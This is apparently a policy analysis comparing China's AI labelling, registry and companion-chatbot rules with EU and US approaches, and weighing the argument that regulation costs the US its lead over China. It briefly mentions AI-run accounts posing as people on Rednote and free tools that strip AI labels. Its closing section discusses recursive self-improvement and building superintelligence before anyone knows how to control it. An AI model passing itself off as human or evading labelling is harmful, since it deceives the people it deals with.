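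The software also flags human work as synthetic. Writers complain that it wrongly flags posts that follow a popular template, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove they don't use AI. These errors encourage people to look for ways around the labels, and the tools are easy to find. Developers publish free label removers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and sellers offer removal as a service on the shopping site Taobao. Some AI companies provide watermark removers that work on their own labels.

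Platforms differ in how much they act against AI misconduct because their businesses differ. Rednote depends on users feeling that they are dealing with other people, and between January and April 2026 it acted on more than a million cases of AI misconduct, including over 800,000 accounts run by AI. A platform that earns money from traffic alone has less reason to act.

Yu's article helps explain why detection is weak. The CAC chose metadata over sturdier digital watermarks because small websites could not manage the more complex technology. Yu writes that it also decided not to make detection mandatory, relying instead on users' declarations and whatever traces platforms identify. But Qian describes active detection as a duty. If platforms share Yu's reading, they have little to fear when they miss a fake. The rules have made it normal for AI services to label the content they produce, but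 they offer much less protection against someone who wants to deceive.

### The European and voluntary alternatives

The European Union is now starting to address the same problem. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable form, according to the *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

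Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a package of amendments, in force since late July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the start date of the transparency rules unchanged. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, however, generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output. Europe therefore has no enforcement record to compare with China's ten months.

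European penalties are far heavier. The maximum for a breach of Article 50 is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL. The maximum under the Algorithm Provisions is 100,000 yuan. But Article 50 places duties only on the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them, while China's rules cover the whole supply chain.

C2PA, the standard that OpenAI, Google and other American companies have adopted voluntarily, attaches a record of origin to a file. It specifies how to mark content but not how to detect unmarked content. The European code of practice discusses error rates and false positives but sets no numerical limits, and China's mandatory standard has none for detection either. Qian suspects that full accuracy is impossible and suggests aiming for a level of AI-enabled disinformation low enough to preserve public trust. That is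 sensible, but none of the three systems defines such a level, so a regulator can call almost any result a success.

### Which lessons would survive elsewhere

Brookings' *The US and its allies should engage with China on AI law* quotes Sheehan's view that these countries "can actually learn a lot from China's approach to governing AI". Some parts of that approach are more useful to them than others.

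The technical findings apply in any country. Taking a screenshot strips metadata, and European regulators can expect the same false positives and the same trade in removal tools. China's remedies are harder to copy. Its police pursue people who post AI-made fake news, and real-name registration makes those people easier to find. A country that protects anonymous speech would have to depend more on the companies.

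A registry could also work in a democracy, as New York's directory suggests. That directory covers public agencies and helps citizens watch their government, whereas China's covers companies and gives the state far more information than it gives the public. Sheehan writes that the rules give people "meaningful protection from Chinese companies" but not from the party-state. Another government could register company algorithms without adopting that imbalance. It could not easily copy China's move from registration to licensing, because a company with access to independent courts could challenge an agency that refused a filing on grounds not in the law. Legislators would have to openly give officials the power to refuse filings and specify when they may use it.

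Perhaps the most useful lesson is to write narrow rules and revise them often. This does not require one-party rule, but it does require a legislature to delegate enough authority to an agency. China's regulators took about eight months after ChatGPT's release to finish a regulation, whereas the European Union had to pass a new law just to change the dates in its AI Act.

### Where the method is going

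The CAC continued this approach on 10 April 2026, when it and four other agencies issued rules on human-like AI services, meaning chatbots that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional contact. Roeingh (2026), in *Love, Simulated*, calls them the first national rules of their kind. The rules forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence and ban virtual partners for minors. Services must remind users to take a break after two hours and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user is in danger of suicide.

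The new rules reuse earlier tools, sometimes in a clearer form. A service must now undergo a security assessment if it has 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These thresholds are much easier to apply than a test of whether a service can "mobilize" society.

Companies responded to the rules immediately. Alibaba's Qianwen closed its companion feature on 15 July 2026, the day the rules took effect. ByteDance's Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang. Tencent's Yuanbao had already closed its companion service in June. The highest fine is only 200,000 yuan, so fines alone cannot explain the response. Regulators can also suspend a service or summon its legal representative, and large companies have to keep dealing with them. Some users lost characters they had talked to for years, including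 ones modeled on dead relatives.

Protection for children is less certain. Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" verify a user's age, and minors can get around identity checks by using someone else's ID. Roeingh still judges that Europe has protected users of AI companions less well than China on several points. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would restrict chatbot features likely to make minors emotionally dependent. Roeingh offers no evidence that the Commission took the idea from China.

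A general AI law is taking much longer. In June 2023 China's cabinet announced that it would prepare a draft that year, and Sheehan expected the narrow rules to lead up to it. In July 2026 the state planning commission promised to speed up the law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that on 3 November one of the commission's officials promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation that would draw on China's experience so far. The official also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

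## Whether regulating AI costs a country its competitive position

Chinese regulators keep adding rules for AI, while American opponents of regulation cite competition with China as the reason to have few. Their view, often called the race argument, is that the country that leads in AI will dominate economically and militarily, and that rules on American developers would give China the lead.

### The argument in its supporters' words

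When Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". That month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which never took effect. Arbel and Tokson (2026), two law professors, quote several of its supporters in their Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*. A technology lobbyist warned that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements for the moratorium said "we can't let China get the upper hand".

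President Trump applied the same reasoning to a voluntary measure in May 2026. He had planned to sign an order inviting companies to let the government test powerful models 90 days before release, but he canceled the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a version that shortened the period to 30 days.

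The argument has often succeeded without much attention to what China requires. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said President Biden's AI order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". By then China had required security assessments of public chatbots for well over a year, which was a heavier burden than the basic safety reporting in Biden's order.

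In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, rejects three assumptions behind the argument that regulating AI weakens a country's competitive position: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows companies substantially, and that the extra speed does more for national security than oversight would. Abiri acknowledges, however, that much of the research on whether regulation slows companies concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

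### How approval could slow companies down

*Kevin Xu on the State of the AI Arms Race* (Frazier, Xu and Patja, 2024), a podcast from December 2024, gives Lawfare's clearest account of the delay. Xu, a technology investor, said that a company in China whose new chatbot performs 30 percent better than its last one must get approval for the new version, or at least register it, before consumers can try it and give feedback. He thought ChatGPT "would have never been released" under such a system and called light regulation one of America's main advantages. But he also wanted government experts to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build nuclear weapons, before the public could use them. On this view, how much a check before release weakens a country's competitive position depends on what the check covers and how long it takes.

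Compliance also takes staff time and computing power. In July 2024 Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* cited a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions and submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. Removing sensitive material from training data takes more time, and engineers who build political guardrails have less time to make the model faster or more useful.

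Sheehan reports that some companies looked at the requirements, decided that meeting them was not worth the effort, and moved from generative AI to industrial applications, while others waited months for approval.

### Sheehan's counterexample

Sheehan nevertheless thinks China's experience counts against the race argument. In the article published the day after Trump signed the order, he wrote that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years under the world's most burdensome AI regulations. When the Interim Measures took effect in mid-2023, China's best models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back, but its leading companies then began producing models that competed with American ones on capability and surpassed them in efficiency. In early 2025, DeepSeek's success wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology stocks.

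Sheehan says that regulation did not cause China's catch-up. He thinks policy matters far less than money, researchers and computing power. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and firms such as Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale. Sheehan thinks more money and computing power also helped American companies regain some of their advantage in the year before he wrote, and he cites the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as an example.

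He also gives some credit to China's narrow rules and its regulators' growing expertise.

The comparison with Washington is the most persuasive part of the case. If Chinese companies could catch up while testing their models on thousands of political questions, American companies are unlikely to lose their lead because of a voluntary 30-day testing program. This rebuts the claim that regulation and competitiveness are incompatible, but not the more modest claim that regulation slows companies somewhat.

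### What else changed at the same time

It is hard to tell whether AI rules weakened China's competitive position, because China was changing in several other ways at the same time. Isolating the effect of the rules would require comparing China with a country that had the same engineers and chips but no AI rules.

China's supply of talent grew quickly. In *Scott Singer on AI and US-China Relations*, a July 2024 Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Singer and Patja, 2024), Singer, then director of the Oxford China Policy Lab, recalled research showing that the number of people earning advanced degrees in science and engineering in China each year had risen from 10,000 to 80,000 in five years, while the American number had only doubled.

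China was at a disadvantage in funding and chips. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Washington imposed broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, between China's first and second AI regulations, and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. Singer described a shortage of computing power as the main story coming out of China and only briefly mentioned the difficulty of complying with content rules. Xu thought the export controls were strict enough to keep China reasonably far behind.

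The chip controls and the AI rules therefore overlapped for nearly the whole period, so it is hard to tell how much each slowed Chinese developers. The growth in talent may also have hidden the delays they caused. If the rules set developers back by two months and better researchers moved them ahead by six, the gap with the United States would still shrink.

Chinese companies could also follow American ones. According to Arbel and Tokson, OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. But the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

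A supporter of the race argument could reply to Sheehan that China could impose heavy rules and still compete because American companies, with fewer restrictions, did much of the exploring. Sheehan's comparison does not rule this out. Xu's remark about ChatGPT supports this reply, since a permission system may do more harm to a company attempting something new than to one copying a proven product.

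Model capability may also be a poor measure of how much regulation harms a country's competitive position. The Interim Measures exempt training and internal use, so a company can keep improving a model while waiting for permission to offer it to the public. Benchmark scores don't measure how long customers waited or show which companies left the market. A better test would compare when the same developer's products became available in China and abroad, and how long each spent under review. Neither Sheehan nor Xu makes this comparison.

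### The share prices of 2021

The first Lawfare article on the rules includes figures that seem to show the financial cost of regulation. Lemert and Runde reported that Alibaba's shares fell by half, from $317 in October 2020 to $159 on 27 August 2021, the day the CAC published the draft Algorithm Provisions.

But the second price is from the day of the draft, so nearly all of the fall came before investors could read it. Some investors may have expected tighter regulation, but it is impossible to tell from two prices how much of the fall was due to that expectation and how much to other events in those ten months.

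A comparison of prices just before and just after publication would be better, but other news would still distort it. On the day of publication, the Wall Street Journal reported that China might ban technology companies with large amounts of consumer data from listing shares overseas. A day earlier, China's highest court and its labor ministry had encouraged workers to sue over the industry's "996" schedule, from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week. China had passed a new privacy law the week before. Within another week, regulators restricted children's video gaming, and Alibaba pledged more than $15 billion to Xi Jinping's "common prosperity" campaign. A crackdown on private tutoring companies was also under way.

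Lemert and Runde do not claim that the draft caused the whole fall. They name Alibaba among several companies that observers expected to suffer. In any case, a share price reflects expected profits, which are different from technical ability. If a ban on unfair personalized pricing reduces Alibaba's profits, the lost money may stay with its customers.

### The forecasts and the gap in late 2026

In 2023 and 2024 some commentators predicted that censorship would keep China behind in AI. The July 2024 Axios article suggested that the demands of China's political system could hold it back more than American chip restrictions. Marianne Lu, a Stanford student, had argued the opposite in the South China Morning Post article *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown*. Lu argued that the content rules affected only public chatbots. A Huawei model that detects faults in the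 ropes on mine cars, for example, produces nothing political to censor. Lu expected limited access to chips and the loss of researchers to the United States to be larger obstacles.

By most estimates, Chinese models have remained months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Its data, which run to the end of 2025, show Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

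The answer also depends on the task. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the leading American models in a front-end coding test, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

Gaps in test scores are even less stable. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the countries' best models at 15 percent early in 2026 and about 3 percent in the autumn. Park's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (2026) reported on 26 October that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth, three points behind the best American model, on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

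Artificial Analysis then made its index harder, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. By early December Kimi K3.1 Pro had dropped to 12th place with 47 points, and no Chinese model was in the top ten. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, led with 65. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, Qi Ruifeng (2026) considers the new tests fairer because they measure whether a model can complete long and difficult work. Kimi's gap to the leading model had grown from three points to 18 because of harder tests and newer American models, not because Kimi had become worse.

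Lu's forecast has held up better than the one in Axios. Chinese developers narrowed the gap under the content rules, and explanations for their recent difficulties focus on other causes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months and blames export controls, China's still-developing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. But Lu underestimated the chatbots, which became some of China's most competitive AI products. Censorship may also have caused a delay of a month or two, which would be hard to detect because estimates of the gap differ by more than that.

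### Whether a lead would last

Even if regulation slows American companies, the race argument depends on the lead being worth forgoing regulation to protect. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it is. They do not examine China's rules, so their argument concerns the value of winning rather than how much regulation slows companies.

Unlike the space race, they write, AI development has no finish line. New military technology gives a country an advantage only until others copy it. A lasting victory would require conquering a rival or permanently preventing it from doing AI research, which few people mean when they talk about winning. In business, customers can easily switch models and also care about price and reliability, so the company with the most capable model may not keep them.

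Arbel and Tokson also argue that developing AI quickly helps competitors. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies spread slowly. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and practical experience that outsiders cannot easily copy. But AI methods spread through research papers, public products and employees who change jobs.

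Arbel and Tokson worry most about safety. A government that believes it is in a race will press developers to shorten testing and commanders to give more decisions to machines. Its rival will see the faster work as a threat and speed up too, so believing in a race helps create one. Arbel and Tokson still think an American lead is worth having, but they want Washington to weigh it against other interests, as it does when regulating medicines or cars.

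The hardest case for Arbel and Tokson is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They accept that this could give a country a durable lead, but only if progress becomes exponential. They expect diminishing returns instead, because each further gain in existing models has required a larger increase in resources. They also expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit progress, and China is rapidly expanding its power supply. Rivals would then catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

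The main objection is that even a temporary lead can be decisive. Suppose self-improving systems achieve in one month what used to take a year. A country six months behind would then lack six years of progress at the old pace, and the leader could gain a military advantage in that time that its rival could not reverse. Zvi Mowshowitz made a related point in *On Kimi K3* in July 2026. He put that model about six months behind the frontier, closer than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

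Knowledge may also spread less easily than before. Most of Arbel and Tokson's examples begin with a published paper or a public product, and a company that keeps its best system for internal research gives competitors less to copy. Qi writes that American companies are already trying to limit the spread of their models' abilities, which forces Chinese developers to rely more on their own data, chips and methods. Qi also suspects that self-improvement is becoming another reason for the American lead. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage to spread some of the knowledge anyway, because AI companies are easier to break into than nuclear facilities.

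Arbel and Tokson make a further argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that a country that builds it before anyone knows how to control it would be in "a race toward a brick wall", however large its lead. They call for cooperation on safety standards and agreements on military AI. Their argument is a strong reason for both countries to slow down together, but it is less useful to a government that expects its rival to refuse.
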